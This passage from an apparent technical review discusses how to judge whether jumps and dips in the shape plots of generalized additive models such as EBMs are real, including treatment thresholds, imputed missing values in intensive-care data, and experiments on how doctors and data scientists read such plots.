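A jump is a difference between two heights, so the intervals around those heights do not directly show whether it is real. Neighbouring points on a fitted curve depend on many of the same records and tend to be too high or too low together, so their difference can be clear even if their intervals overlap. In principle, it is simple to calculate an interval for the difference itself. Both heights are weighted sums of the same outcomes, so one can subtract one set of weights from the other and put the result into the same formula.

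The theory needs some strong assumptions. The true relation must be additive, and each true curve must have limited steepness, which rules out real jumps. The random error must vary equally for all cases. The outcome must be a quantity; Fang and colleagues leave yes/no outcomes for later work, so the method does not yet apply to a model of hospital deaths. A tree's cuts may not depend on the outcomes that set its leaf values. The simplest algorithm also assumes that the features share no signal at all, while a second version only requires that no two features are too similar.

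They tested the second version on artificial data with 1,000 cases and between 5 and 20 features. Intervals from an EBM with 250 bootstrap runs, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, did so 29% of the time with 5 features and 51% with 20. The new intervals stayed within about half a percentage point of 95%, but they were five to seven times as wide. The predictions were also worse. With 20 features, the typical error was 1.00, compared with 0.58 for the EBM.

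These figures are for the whole prediction, not for single curves. Some curves in the artificial data had a sudden jump, which the theory excludes, but we can't tell from an overall coverage rate whether the intervals were right at the jumps. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat an EBM's error bars as 95% intervals. InterpretML's default bars show only one standard deviation, so a reader who uses them as the cutoff for which bumps and jumps are real will probably accept too many.

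### Treatments that start at a round number

Some jumps have an explanation, such as a treatment threshold. Suppose the risk of death rises steadily with some blood value in untreated patients, treatment holds the risk at a fixed level, and doctors treat everyone above a round number. If that number is too high, the risk keeps rising past the point where treatment would have helped, then drops suddenly at the threshold. Patients just above the threshold do die less often than patients just below it, but this is because they are treated, not because anything in the body changes at that value.

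This is the main idea of Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*. They simulated eight cases, combining four kinds of treatment benefit with either strict or loose use of a threshold. Strict use could produce a sharp break in the risk curve, and loose use turned that break into a hump, where the curve rises and then falls.

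They also built a test for each shape. To test a jump, the program replaces the step with a short straight slope between the neighbouring steps and compares how well the two versions fit the observed outcomes. The version with the jump has an advantage because training chose its heights to fit the data. Even the two bins with 20 and 26 deaths fit slightly better with two heights than with one. So the analyst has to compare the improvement in fit with how much it varies across bootstrap runs (the researchers used 100). To find humps, the program looks for places where the slope changes from rising to falling. It ignores valleys because they usually mark the healthy range of a measurement.

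The evidence for the treatment explanation varies widely between examples. It is weakest for the pneumonia patients treated at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Their risk rises sharply when systolic blood pressure falls below 80, and the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, climbs steeply and then flattens. Lengerich and colleagues infer a treatment threshold from the shape of each curve and from the round number where it changes. But they put the flattening at 40 in one place and at 35 in another, and since both are round numbers, roundness is weak evidence of a threshold.

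For intensive care, they had records of the treatments themselves in MIMIC-IV. It is the latest of three collections from the same hospital and covers 76,540 hospital stays. A healthy level of sodium in the blood is between 135 and 145. The risk of death rises above that range but falls again from 150, and patients above 155 have a lower risk than patients at 145. The treatment records show that patients with levels above about 150 get more water and electrolyte replacement. For creatinine, another measure of kidney function, the risk is highest between 3 and 5 and falls sharply at very high levels. The use of continuous dialysis jumps at 3 and again at 6.

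The treatment records are much better evidence than the shape of a curve, because they could have shown no change at these values. They do not prove that the treatments lowered the risk. People on long-term dialysis, for example, often have very high creatinine without being acutely ill, and they could lower the curve regardless of what the hospital does. Lengerich and colleagues say that prospective studies would be needed to establish the cause, and that some apparent jumps may only reflect sparse data.

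They also compared the three collections, which span three decades of care. In the oldest, the risk jumped at ages 50, 55 and 60. These jumps faded in the later data, while the one at 80 remained. The researchers attribute the change to better clinical practice. They may be right, but the jumps could also have faded because they were partly noise and the sample grew. The oldest collection has 24,509 stays, less than a third as many as the newest. A small sample cannot explain the dips for sodium and creatinine, which remain in the largest sample.

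If the treatment explanation is correct, very high sodium looks safer than moderately high sodium because doctors treat it aggressively. As with asthma, the low score would then be no reason to withhold treatment.

### Patients nobody measured

Filling in missing values with the average caused the drop in the PF ratio, a more mundane explanation that is also easier to check. In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) report that 60% of the intensive-care patients had no measurement, so patients given the average outnumber those whose measured ratio was close to it. (They give the average as 323.6, while Chang and colleagues, using the same collection, give 332.) Clinicians often skip the test if a patient's fingertip quickly regains its colour after a pinch, which is a sign of good oxygen levels.

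Evidence from outside the plot is almost conclusive that this spike comes from missing values filled in as 323.6. Anyone can count the records at that value, and knowing when doctors skip the test explains why those patients do well. The spike hardly affects the model's accuracy as long as the data keep arriving in this form. But it is dangerous for a patient with impaired lungs and a measured ratio near 323, because the model scores that patient as healthy. Editing the curve cannot help, because the same step applies to both measured and missing values. Chen and colleagues recommend giving missing values a code of their own, such as −1, before training.

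They also wrote a program to search for such spikes. For every bin, it computes the second difference, which measures how abruptly the curve changes direction there, and it flags the most unusual bins, about 5% of the total. It then checks whether the bin containing the feature's average is among them. In the intensive-care data, that bin was flagged for 4 out of 13 continuous features, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. The spike for heart rate was so slight that the researchers had missed it when they looked at the plot.

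More sophisticated ways of filling in missing values do not always avoid the problem. Chen and colleagues tried predicting each missing value from the patient's other features with a random forest, and copying it from the most similar patients. The curve for urea, another blood test, had many small spikes. The patients and their outcomes were the same each time, so differences between the curves come from how the missing values were filled in. For the PF ratio, both methods filled in values that were mostly too low. This spread healthy patients across the range from 0 to 800, where they lowered the predicted risk of people with poor lungs. That is arguably worse than one large spike, because nothing on the plot shows where the problem is.

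The researchers also trained EBMs to predict whether a measurement would be missing from a patient's record, which helps explain why values are missing. They could predict this almost perfectly for sodium. The best predictor was whether the record included bilirubin, because the larger blood panel covers both. A urea test was more likely to be missing if the patient's temperature was normal, which fits the idea that doctors order fewer tests for people who seem well.

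### Telling the cases apart

A sensible first step is to count the records around the detail. For a jump of size d between two bins to be at least twice its standard error, each bin needs about

8 / (d² · p(1 − p))

records, again treating the bins as raw estimates. At a death rate of 10%, a jump of 0.3 takes about 1,000 patients on each side, and a jump of 0.1 takes about 9,000. Counting also reveals stretches with no data at all. The pneumonia records have such a gap where the normal heart rates should be, and Chen and colleagues found that the EBM's curve runs straight through it and adds 0.22 to the risk of anyone in it. And if far too many records share one exact value, somebody may have filled it in.

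The next check is to refit the model, though its value depends on what the analyst changes. New random subsamples test whether a detail depends on a few records. A different training method can also help, but a spline that shows no jump is weak evidence against one, because splines turn jumps into slopes. Agreement between two tree-based methods is not decisive either, since both the EBM and the XGBoost model learned the false jump in blood pressure at 225. A better test, used by Chang and colleagues, is to train a smooth model, draw artificial outcomes from it, fit the EBM to those, and see whether the jump comes back and how large it is. Doing this a few dozen times gives a fair idea of what the method produces on its own. If missing values are the suspected cause, the analyst can change how they are filled in.

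Confidence intervals help only with noise. For example, 60% of the patients have the same PF ratio, so the height of the curve at that value is probably its most precisely estimated point. A very good interval would correctly show that the dip there is not due to sampling noise, but this would make the dip look more trustworthy without revealing the filled-in values.

Outside knowledge is indispensable but easy to misuse, because people are good at finding explanations for a bump they have already seen. Round numbers are especially tempting. About 44% of whole-number blood pressures lie within five units of a multiple of 25, so a dip "near" such a number is not much of a coincidence. An explanation is worth more if it predicts something one can check elsewhere. If doctors start a treatment at some value, its use should rise there, and if somebody filled in missing measurements, there should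 be many identical records. Lengerich and colleagues checked the treatment records for sodium and creatinine. They offer no such check for the jump in pneumonia deaths at a blood pressure of 80, where a treatment threshold remains a plausible guess.

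## How well people read shape plots in experiments

All of these checks require someone to notice a dip or jump and read it correctly. Lou and colleagues assumed people had that skill in 2012, and Dervovic and colleagues tested people on coefficients rather than curves. The main experiments with actual plots are small, involving twelve doctors, twelve data scientists and fifty people with some training in machine learning.

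### What an experiment can measure

"Understanding a shape plot" is too vague to score, so researchers set narrower tasks.

| Task | Example | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading off a value | What does a breathing rate of 38 contribute? | Finding one point on one curve |
| Judging a statement | Is the risk lower at 35 breaths a minute than at 30? | Comparing parts of one curve |
| Simulating a prediction | What will the model predict for this patient, and how will that change if the temperature rises? | Combining curves, or subtracting two heights on one of them |
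| Deciding whether to keep a curve | Should the hospital's model include this? | Knowledge of patients and treatments, and a view of how good a curve has to be |
| Reporting confidence | How certain are you that you understand this curve? | Only an opinion |

Reading a value, judging a statement and simulating a prediction all test the question about the model, because the plots supply the right answers. Researchers call the ability to work out a model's output simulatability. Deciding whether to keep a curve involves the questions about the population and about intervention, because a doctor has to consider whether the relation holds among real patients and whether acting on it would be safe. Researchers have no correct answers to score these decisions against, so they usually look at whether readers agree with each other. Confidence ratings test none of the four questions, but they can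 reveal people who are sure of wrong answers. None of these tasks tests whether a reader knows that an equally accurate model might have a different curve.

Scores on yes/no statements also need a correction for guessing. If a reader knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/2. A reader who knows half the answers therefore has an expected score of 75%.

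### Twelve doctors in Münster

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) recruited twelve volunteers from the anaesthesia and intensive-care department of the University Hospital in Münster, Germany: four residents, four specialists and four doctors with a scientific background.

The model was a GA2M that used data from the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. The researchers trained it on 14,681 stays from MIMIC-III, a predecessor of MIMIC-IV. For each of 17 measurements, they computed the average and the standard deviation (how much it fluctuated) over the 48 hours. This gave 34 curves, and they added 34 heatmaps. A version with 714 features was more accurate (an AUC of 0.872 against 0.850), but it would have had 714 curves and about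 254,500 heatmaps, far too many for anyone to review.

Sixty-eight plots were too many for a questionnaire, so a machine-learning researcher and two doctors picked eight, two from each of four types: curves for an average, curves for a fluctuation, heatmaps of two averages, and heatmaps of an average and a fluctuation. One plot of each type agreed with medical knowledge and the other contradicted it.

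Each doctor watched a ten-minute video about the model and then filled in a paper questionnaire while viewing the plots on a screen. Moving the mouse over a plot displayed the exact values. For each plot, the doctor had to read off the risk at a given value and find a value with a given risk. The doctor then answered yes or no to three to five statements, such as that a breathing rate around 20 had the lowest risk. Finally, the doctor decided whether to include the plot in the model, rated their certainty on a seven-level scale, and wrote down what had helped and hindered them.

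The doctors read off values correctly 91% of the time. Most of their mistakes came from rounding or from reading a neighbouring bin. Hegselmann and colleagues consider this accuracy very weak evidence of understanding, and included the task mainly to familiarise the doctors with each plot.

The statements were harder. The twelve doctors each answered thirty, and 83% of their 360 answers were correct. After the correction for guessing, that is the score of somebody who knows about two thirds of the answers. This is respectable after a ten-minute video, but less reassuring for anyone who wants doctors to check a model. If errors fell at random, a doctor with this score would answer four statements about the same curve correctly less than half the time (0.83⁴ ≈ 0.47). At the same rate, a reviewer who drew four conclusions from each of the model's 68 plots would get about 46 of the 272 wrong.

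Hegselmann and colleagues found no large difference between how well doctors read plots that contradicted medical knowledge and how well they read the others. This suggests that the doctors didn't rely on guesses, although their training would have let them guess some answers without looking at the plot, such as whether risk rises as breathing gets faster. There was also no large difference between curves and heatmaps. In the simpler task of reading off values, the curves for fluctuations caused the most trouble.

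The wording of the statements hides a different mistake, which is reading the model's curve as evidence of cause and effect. In some statements, a value "is associated with" a high risk, while in others it "leads to" a higher than average probability of death. The answer key is the model's curve in both cases, so a doctor who took "leads to" literally and concluded that a steady heart rate causes death would have earned the same point as one who was only describing the model.

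The median certainty rating was "Certain", the second-highest level. The doctors with a scientific background were the most confident, although the specialists answered more statements correctly (89% against 82%). Residents scored 78% and were the least confident. Hegselmann and colleagues warn that doctors may overestimate how well they understand the plots. That is plausible, but they asked for one rating per plot, not one per statement, so their averages do not show whether doctors felt certain about the answers they got wrong.

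### Which curves should stay

On whether to include each plot in the model, the doctors hardly agreed at all. Hegselmann and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance)

which is 1 if everybody agrees about every plot and about 0 if the answers match no more often than chance would produce. Across the twelve doctors alpha was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.10.

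Alpha was so low that the doctors probably did not reject the four plots that contradicted medical knowledge much more often than the ordinary ones. If nine of the twelve doctors had kept each ordinary plot and only three had kept each of those four, alpha would have been about 0.19, well above the top of the interval.

This matters for the argument from the asthma curve, which is that a GAM lets an expert see a dangerous pattern and remove it. The doctors in Münster read the plots fairly well, but knowing which plots one doctor kept would barely have helped predict which ones a colleague would keep. Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement and think the doctors applied different standards. Some included many plots and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others wanted only plots that matched what they knew.

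The comparison with asthma is not quite fair, though. A model that rates asthma as protective contradicts something every doctor knows, whereas the team that chose the plots often struggled to decide whether a heatmap contradicted medical knowledge. The doctors also decided alone, about a model that nobody was going to use. A hospital could have its doctors discuss the plots first, and Hegselmann and colleagues recommend regular reviews by a team from several disciplines. Their experiment could not test whether discussion would produce agreement or better decisions.

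### What got in the doctors' way

The two most common complaints, with seven mentions each, were that heatmaps showed only a weak signal without sharp borders, and that the risk fluctuated with small changes in the measurement. Six comments were about parts of a plot that contradicted medical knowledge. Five were about bins too small to tell apart or to find with the mouse, and another five about strange risks at very high or very low values. One doctor found base-10 log-odds, the scale on the risk axis, hard to interpret. None of the questions asked for a probability, so participants didn't have to do the conversion that so many respondents at JP Morgan had failed to do.

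The doctors wrote nine times that the plots were easy to use and five times that straight-line relationships were easy to interpret.

The complaints about bins and about extreme values both arise because each bin is meant to hold about the same number of patients. Where there are many patients, the bins become too narrow to see, and where there are few, a single wide bin gives the same risk to people with very different values. The software used 256 bins by default. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest using fewer, which might also flatten the fluctuations.

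The test was in some ways easier than reviewing the real model. The team left invisible bins out of the questions about values and avoided plots with meaningless features, such as the standard deviation of an ordinal score. When several plots were suitable, they preferred those with more influence on the predictions, and many of the other heatmaps had almost none.

The results may not generalise well beyond the twelve volunteers. The paper reports a score of 0.83 ± 0.02, but this treats the 360 answers as independent, when they come from only twelve people and thirty statements. If the typical statement were 20 percentage points harder or easier than average, the choice of statements alone would add a standard error of nearly 4 points. The differences between the groups are even less certain. A group of three residents who were as good as the specialists and one who guessed throughout would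 have scored 79%, about what the residents actually scored.

The team also wrote the questionnaire themselves and had tried it on only two doctors. It was in English, although the participants spoke German. But Hegselmann and colleagues wrote their protocol before the study and report where they departed from it. The results are good evidence that doctors can learn to read these plots quickly and do much better than chance, since clustered errors could not plausibly explain a score of 83% when guessing would give 50%. The study does not establish an error rate that a hospital could rely on, or which kinds of plot are hardest to read.

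### Curves beside single cases

The doctors looked at one plot at a time. People who work with models often want to know why a particular house or patient got a particular prediction, and they may use the curves quite differently for that. In *Gamut*, Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) built an interactive program to study this. They invited 200 randomly selected data scientists at Microsoft and chose 12 of the 33 who replied. Half of the 12 had only a year's experience with machine learning.

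The program, also named Gamut, shows the shape plots next to a chart that adds up a single case's contributions, one after another, to reach its prediction. Selecting a house puts a dot on every curve at that house's value. In one example, two houses have nearly the same predicted price, $190,606 and $188,620, but the quality rating adds $22,295 to the first prediction and subtracts $14,340 from the second. A histogram below each curve shows how many records lie in each part of the range.

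The sessions lasted an hour and a half. After a tutorial on diamond prices, participants chose two more models, one that predicted a quantity such as house prices and one that predicted a yes/no outcome such as heart disease. They wrote down their hypotheses about each model, then explored it while thinking aloud, with about ten prepared questions to guide them.

All twelve participants used both the curves and the charts for single cases, often switching between them. To explain what a feature did, they used its curve and checked the histogram to see where the data were. To explain one prediction, they looked at where the dots fell on the curves. The least experienced tended to prefer single cases, people with more expertise used the curves more, and the most expert combined the two. One participant noticed from a single case that the many small contributions at the end of the chart added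 up to a substantial part of the prediction, so looking only at the most important features would have been misleading. The same problem arose with the readmission patient whose six largest contributions explained so little of a high risk.

Hohman and colleagues report that every participant successfully answered all the questions, both the prepared ones and their own. This is weaker evidence than the doctors' 83%, because the paper gives no scoring rule and no comparison with people who lacked the curves or the single-case charts. The program also did most of the arithmetic, displaying what the whole prediction would become at each value as a user moved the mouse along a curve. The sessions therefore show that data scientists can explore a GAM with good software, but not that they could work out its predictions from the plots.

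Some participants at first thought a chart for one case described the whole model, though by the end everybody understood how the views fitted together. A more lasting problem was that participants were eager to explain what they saw without first asking whether it was correct. A later study of data scientists examined this tendency directly. Many participants also said they used models to learn about their data, which shifts the question from the model to the population. One participant, who had a doctorate in statistics, raised the problem of correlated features.

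Hohman and colleagues used splines for all the models, so no participant had to read the step-shaped plots of an EBM. The datasets had only 7 to 36 features, and participants could choose one on a familiar subject. Their ratings of the program averaged at least 6 out of 7 on every item, and all twelve wanted to use it on their own data. But these responses, like the doctors' certainty, do not measure how well people understood the plots.

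### Curves against trees

In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) compared shape plots with another way of presenting a model, which neither of the two earlier experiments did. The 50 participants were either doctoral students in scientific and technical fields or graduates who had taken a machine learning course.

The researchers trained several simpler models to imitate a neural network that predicted demand for hired bicycles. These included a tree-based GAM, a linear model, and a decision tree, in which the reader follows a series of yes/no questions to a number. The GAM's curves describe the GAM exactly but only approximate the network. Each participant saw a larger or smaller version of one of the simple models and answered the same six questions. The researchers asked participants to rank the features, to describe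 how demand depended on the hour, and to say how the prediction would change if the temperature rose from 15 to 20 at 11 o'clock. They also told participants that the data contained one error and asked where it might be.

| | Curves, 5 features | Tree, 4 levels | Curves, 2 features | Tree, 2 levels | Linear, 2 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked the top two features correctly | 75% | 58% | 100% | 86% | 83% |
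| Described the two daily peaks | 75% | 0% | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| Computed the change in prediction | 33% | 25% | 14% | 100% | 83% |
| Found the data error | 33% | 8% | – | – | – |
| Average time in minutes | 11.7 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 5.2 |

The curves were clearly best for seeing a shape. Three quarters of the people with five curves noticed that demand peaks in the morning and again in the late afternoon, and many connected this with commuting. Nobody with a tree noticed the two peaks. Most of the people with the larger tree described a single rise and fall, presumably because a tree splits the effect of the hour across several branches. The percentages suggest that each of these two groups had twelve people. If so, a difference of nine against none is very unlikely to be chance.

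Everyone with the linear model described bicycle demand as rising through the day, and this group was also the fastest. They had read the model correctly, but their conclusion about demand was false because a straight line can only rise or fall.

The result for the change in prediction is surprising, because an additive model should make this task easy. The reader has to find the height of the temperature curve at 15 and at 20 and subtract, and the hour makes no difference. Yet only about four of twelve people managed it with five curves and one of seven with two, while all seven with the small tree did. Tan and colleagues do not explain the failures. Readers may have thought they had to take the hour into account. A simpler possible explanation is that readers have to estimate the height of a curve from an axis, whereas trees and linear models come with printed numbers, and the paper does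 not define how close an answer had to be. The doctors in Münster, who could get exact values by pointing with a mouse, read single heights much more successfully. Anyone who prints shape plots for readers who need numbers should probably print the numbers as well.

Trees lose this advantage as they get larger. With four levels instead of two, the share of correct answers fell from 100% to 25%, and the average time nearly tripled. The small tree also imitated the network much less accurately.

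The data error was in the seasons, with demand recorded as low in spring and high in winter. Finding it took some knowledge of the world as well as a correct reading, as does noticing that asthma should not protect people from pneumonia. Four of the twelve people with curves found it, against one of twelve with the tree. A difference that large would arise by chance about a third of the time, so this is weak evidence that curves are better than trees at exposing errors. The eight people with curves who missed the error may be more telling, because they had only five plots to look at, knew there was an error, and needed no special training to doubt that people prefer cycling in winter.

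Tan and colleagues conclude that practitioners could make better use of the curves than of the alternatives. Their results support this for ranking features and describing shapes, but the results from the two-feature models suggest the opposite for computing a change in the prediction.

### When one feature has several curves

Pairwise terms complicate all of these tasks because a reader has to combine a curve with a heatmap. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) presents an alternative, the CALM, which gives a feature several curves and uses the other features to determine which one applies. For example, a CALM could have one temperature curve for working days and another for weekends. The reader picks the curve that applies and reads it like any other.

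In the paper's study, 25 people, from novices to experts, worked with both CALMs and a GA2M. The study measured how many questions they answered correctly, how well they computed changes in predictions, and how easy they found the plots. Participants received written instructions on how to choose a curve and how to allow for the jumps that occur when changing one feature switches another feature to a different curve.

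The design does not allow a clean comparison of the two formats. After a warm-up on an artificial model, everyone answered the CALM questions first and saw the GA2M only for bicycle data. By then they had practice, which would help them with the GA2M, but they may also have been tired. The paper acknowledges that neither the order nor the difficulty of the datasets was balanced. A better experiment would use the same datasets for both formats and randomly assign half the participants to start with the GA2M.

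*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) assumes that EBMs are "fully interpretable to human users" and investigates which of several equally accurate GAMs best suits a particular person. If readers differ enough for this choice to matter, an average score can hide people who cannot read the plots at all. In Münster, the specialists made no mistakes reading off values, while the residents got about one in six wrong.

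### Full marks on a misleading curve

The answer keys in these experiments came almost entirely from the models, so a person could score well by understanding a model that was wrong. For example, the pneumonia model's heart-rate curve raises the risk across the normal range, where the model had no data. On a similar questionnaire about that model, a doctor would get a point for agreeing, wrongly, that patients with a heart rate of 80 have above-average risk, and would lose it for disagreeing because 80 is normal.

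A researcher could test both kinds of understanding by training an EBM on the artificial outcomes that Chang and colleagues used to compare training methods, then showing people its curves. Participants would answer some questions about what the model predicts, scored against those curves, and others about which of the bumps and jumps exist in the population, scored against the true curves. A reader could do very well on one set and badly on the other. Hegselmann, Hohman, Tan and their colleagues ran no test of this kind.

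Participants also did not have to add up a whole model by hand or reason about features that change together. The intensive-care model in Münster had separate curves for three parts of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, and another for the total. When a patient wakes up, all four change. A doctor could assess every statement about each curve correctly and still misjudge how much waking up lowers the predicted risk. Hegselmann and colleagues noticed this difficulty while preparing the questionnaire and point out that readers have to interpret such curves together.

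The researchers had also built histograms of the patients into their software, but they left these and confidence intervals out of the experiment to keep it simple. One doctor complained that the number of patients in each bin was unclear. Without that number, none of the twelve doctors could tell whether a jump was based on thousands of patients or on twenty.

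## How readers treat fine detail

Suppose a doctor looks at a model's curve for systolic blood pressure. The risk climbs until the pressure reaches 175, drops by 0.3 in log-odds, stays low for a few units and then climbs again. The doctor might respond to this dip in one of four ways.

1. Not seeing it. The doctor comes away with the impression of a rising curve.
2. Discounting it. The doctor sees the dip but sets it aside as noise, or as too small to matter.
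3. Taking it as something the model does: "This model scores a patient at 177 lower than a patient at 173."
4. Taking it as a fact about the world: "Patients at 177 die less often than patients at 173."

A doctor who missed the dip and a doctor who discounted it could both report that risk rises with blood pressure. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask both to point out every place where the curve falls. The researcher could then ask what the model outputs at 177, and separately whether real patients at 177 are likely to do better. A careful reader who discounts the dip might say that the model's output falls but that patients probably do no better.

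### One dip that is noise and one that is real

A GAM uses every step of its curves to calculate predictions, including steps caused by noise. A reader who discounts a dip as noise may therefore misjudge what the model will output, even if they are right that the dip doesn't exist in the population.

Two dips of the same depth change the model's log-odds equally, even if one of them is false. One example is the false drop at 175 in the blood pressure curve, which tree-based models learned from artificial outcomes even though the true curve was smooth. Another is the fall in risk at very high sodium levels, which persists in the largest collection of intensive-care records. Suppose both dips are 0.3 deep, and a patient's log-odds would be −1.0 without the dip, a probability of 0.27. Inside either dip, the model gives −1.3, or 0.21. If a hospital admits everyone with a risk of 0.25 or more,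 this patient is sent home because of the dip. A reader who ignored either dip would wrongly expect the model to recommend admission.

At a blood pressure of 177, the true risk is still 0.27, so the reader who ignored the dip has a better estimate than the model's. At a very high sodium level, the true risk is 0.21, and the model's estimate is better than the reader's.

| Response | About the model | About the population, if the dip is noise | About the population, if the dip is real |
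|---|---|---|---|
| Not seeing it | Wrong | Right by luck | Wrong |
| Discounting it altogether | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Taking it as something the model does | Right | No claim | No claim |
| Taking it as a fact about the world | Right | Wrong | Right |

How much a reader should discount a detail depends on the amount of data behind it. Suppose the true jumps between neighbouring bins typically have a size of about τ, and the observed jump has a standard error of s. If both the true jumps and the errors follow bell curves centred on zero, the best estimate of the true jump is

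observed jump × τ²/(τ² + s²)

Suppose τ is 0.1, the observed jump is 0.3 and the death rate is 10%. With 200 patients in each bin, s is about 0.33 and the multiplier is 0.08, so the best estimate of the jump is about 0.025. With 20,000 patients in each bin, s is 0.033 and the multiplier is 0.9, so the best estimate is 0.27. A reader should therefore discount almost all of the jump in the small sample and little of it in the large one, though the two look identical on a plot without a histogram. The value of τ here is a guess, and the multiplier, like the earlier standard errors, is for raw bin estimates, so it would discount an EBM's smoothed curve too much. For the question about the model, the multiplier is always 1.

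Readers sometimes discount a detail because it is small, even if they don't think it is noise. This can be reasonable for a single prediction, since a step of 0.02 changes a probability by at most half a percentage point. But if a patient falls on the low side of such a step in each of thirty curves, the steps add up to 0.6, which can change the probability by almost 15 points.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, which proposed giving a feature several curves, warns that its plots show what the model does and that conclusions about how the data arose need further assumptions. Its instructions to participants also marked hidden jumps with arrows, showing whether the model's output would change by more or less than the visible curve suggested. Participants who followed these instructions would not have discounted the jumps.

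*SeqMaestro* (2026), which uses EBMs to study nucleotide sequences, says that a jump means the model found a threshold. It says a biologist can then build a sequence that crosses the threshold to see whether the effect is a switch or a gradient. "Found" is a little strong, since an EBM makes steps even when the true relationship is smooth. But the experiment can expose that mistake, and it also tests the effect of changing the feature. The paper adds that a steep or extreme part of a curve may rest on very few sequences, which readers can check on a strip below the plot.

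### What people keep when they redraw a line

There seems to be no published experiment that shows people GAM plots with real and false bumps and records which bumps they discount. The closest is probably *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024), which recruited 83 people online. Participants worked out how changes in a feature would affect a prediction, then ranked plots by mental effort, compared them in pairs and rated them on a nine-point scale. These judgments measure how demanding a plot feels, which is only indirect evidence about discounting, because a person could find a jagged curve tiring and still believe every bump in it.

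Some of the evidence on how readers treat fine detail comes from ordinary line charts. In *Visual Stenography* (Proma, Correll and colleagues, 2025), 20 engineering students redrew line charts on a tablet. All had done research in visualisation, and all but one were graduate students. The charts came from nine real datasets, including share prices, homicides in Chicago and daily temperatures. The researchers prepared each chart at five noise levels, from no added noise to noise with about a third of the power of the original signal. Each student saw every dataset once, at a randomly chosen noise level. The charts had no axes, and the students did not know what the data were about. They had to draw in a single stroke and emphasise whatever seemed significant, and they knew that their copies did not have to be exact.

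Of the 180 sketches, 115 (64%) kept all the main features, including the noise. Another 33 (18%) kept the trend but dropped the peaks, valleys and regular cycles, and 29 (16%) left out only the noise. The remaining three fit none of these descriptions. Four students copied the noise in every sketch, while the others varied their approach from chart to chart.

Students who left the noise out of their sketches had probably seen it and discounted it, since the original chart stayed on the screen. Most sketches kept the noise, which is evidence against the idea that people automatically smooth a jagged line. Students often drew it with less jitter than in the original, to show that the line was noisy without tracing each wiggle. When the charts got noisier, students more often drew only the trend, leaving out real peaks along with the noise.

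Six months later, 12 of the students returned for a second experiment. They saw a chart for ten seconds and then chose which of several earlier sketches best captured its important aspects. After excluding one dataset because of an error, the researchers had 96 choices. Students chose a sketch that kept the noise 35 times, a trend-only sketch 31 times and a sketch with the noise removed 30 times. Choosing at random would have given roughly similar numbers, but the student's stated reason fitted the choice in 76 of the 96 cases. The mismatches included the temperature data, where students often gave reasons for keeping the detail and then picked a sketch that showed only the trend.

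The students generally ranked the trend as the most important feature of a line chart and noise as the least. They also had trouble telling real peaks from noise. One said this was difficult without knowing what the data were about, and another pointed out that extreme values matter a great deal in a chart of a patient's heart rate.

The study did not measure what students thought the wiggles meant. A student might copy a wiggle without believing that it means anything, or omit it just to finish the drawing. The charts also plotted data over time, so removing the noise could bring a sketch closer to the process behind the data. But removing a wiggle from a shape plot makes it a less accurate description of the model.

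People can see a trend through some noise. In an experiment in *At a Glance* (2018), 47 people looked at a noisy line for half a second and had to say which of four basic shapes it came from. When there was little noise, nearly all their answers were correct. *At a Glance* speculates that people would do worse if the noise changed more slowly along the line, because it could then resemble a different basic shape. The dip in the blood-pressure curve is more like this slow noise. It is a single feature several units wide, and a reader can't dismiss it as jitter.

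### Straight lines, steps and memory

Psychologists have found in many tasks that people prefer simple explanations of sparse, noisy data. *The Human Kernel* (Wilson, Dann and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with the sequence 9, 15, 21. Most people would guess that the next number is 27, not 149.5, although each fits some rule.

This preference helps people guess an unknown function from a few points. If most real relationships are fairly smooth, ignoring small wiggles will usually bring the guess closer to the truth. A shape plot, however, already shows the model's whole function, so there is nothing to guess. Readers used to looking for the trend in noisy data may still treat the curve as noisy measurements and look for a simpler curve behind it. That would be sensible if they were estimating the relationship in the population, but they would misunderstand the model, because the wiggles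 are part of its function. This account of how people read shape plots is a conjecture, since the experiments on simplicity used other tasks.

People can also recognise abrupt steps and expect more of them, despite their preference for simplicity. Wilson and colleagues asked 40 people to continue two patterns, a sawtooth and a staircase. The responses varied, but one group continued the teeth of the sawtooth, and many people continued the staircase plausibly. A standard statistical model that assumes smoothness could not learn much from the staircase. But these patterns were regular and free of noise, so participants had no reason to discount any detail, whereas the steps of an EBM vary in width and height, and some may be noise.

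Whether people assume a straight line also depends on what they can see. In older experiments, participants usually saw one example at a time, had to remember the rest, and tended to expect straight lines. When other researchers showed all the points together, people could continue much more complicated curves. León Villagrá, Preda and Lucas (2018), in *Data Availability and Function Extrapolation*, tested whether memory explains the difference. They assigned each of 322 people a straight line, a quadratic curve or a wave to learn from 40 points, then asked them to predict 40 more without feedback. One group saw a scatter plot that kept all the points in view, another saw a plot where each point disappeared after they answered, and a third saw the values as the lengths of bars, also one at a time.

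The average error was 0.10 for people who could see all the points and 0.19 for each of the other two groups, on a scale where the full height of the vertical axis is 1. Having to rely on memory therefore nearly doubled the error, while whether people saw dots or bars made little difference. Errors were largest for the wave, at 0.24, compared with 0.11 for the straight line.

The researchers then compared people's answers with a simple model of a learner who strongly expects straight lines. Before any data, the model assigns a rising line about 800 times the probability of a wave. One version learned from all 40 points, and another, meant to represent limited memory, learned from only the last five. For the wave, the five-point version predicted a rising line, but many of the people who had to rely on memory still made predictions that went up and down. León Villagrá and colleagues conclude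 that their model underestimates people's ability to infer non-monotonic functions, which change direction.

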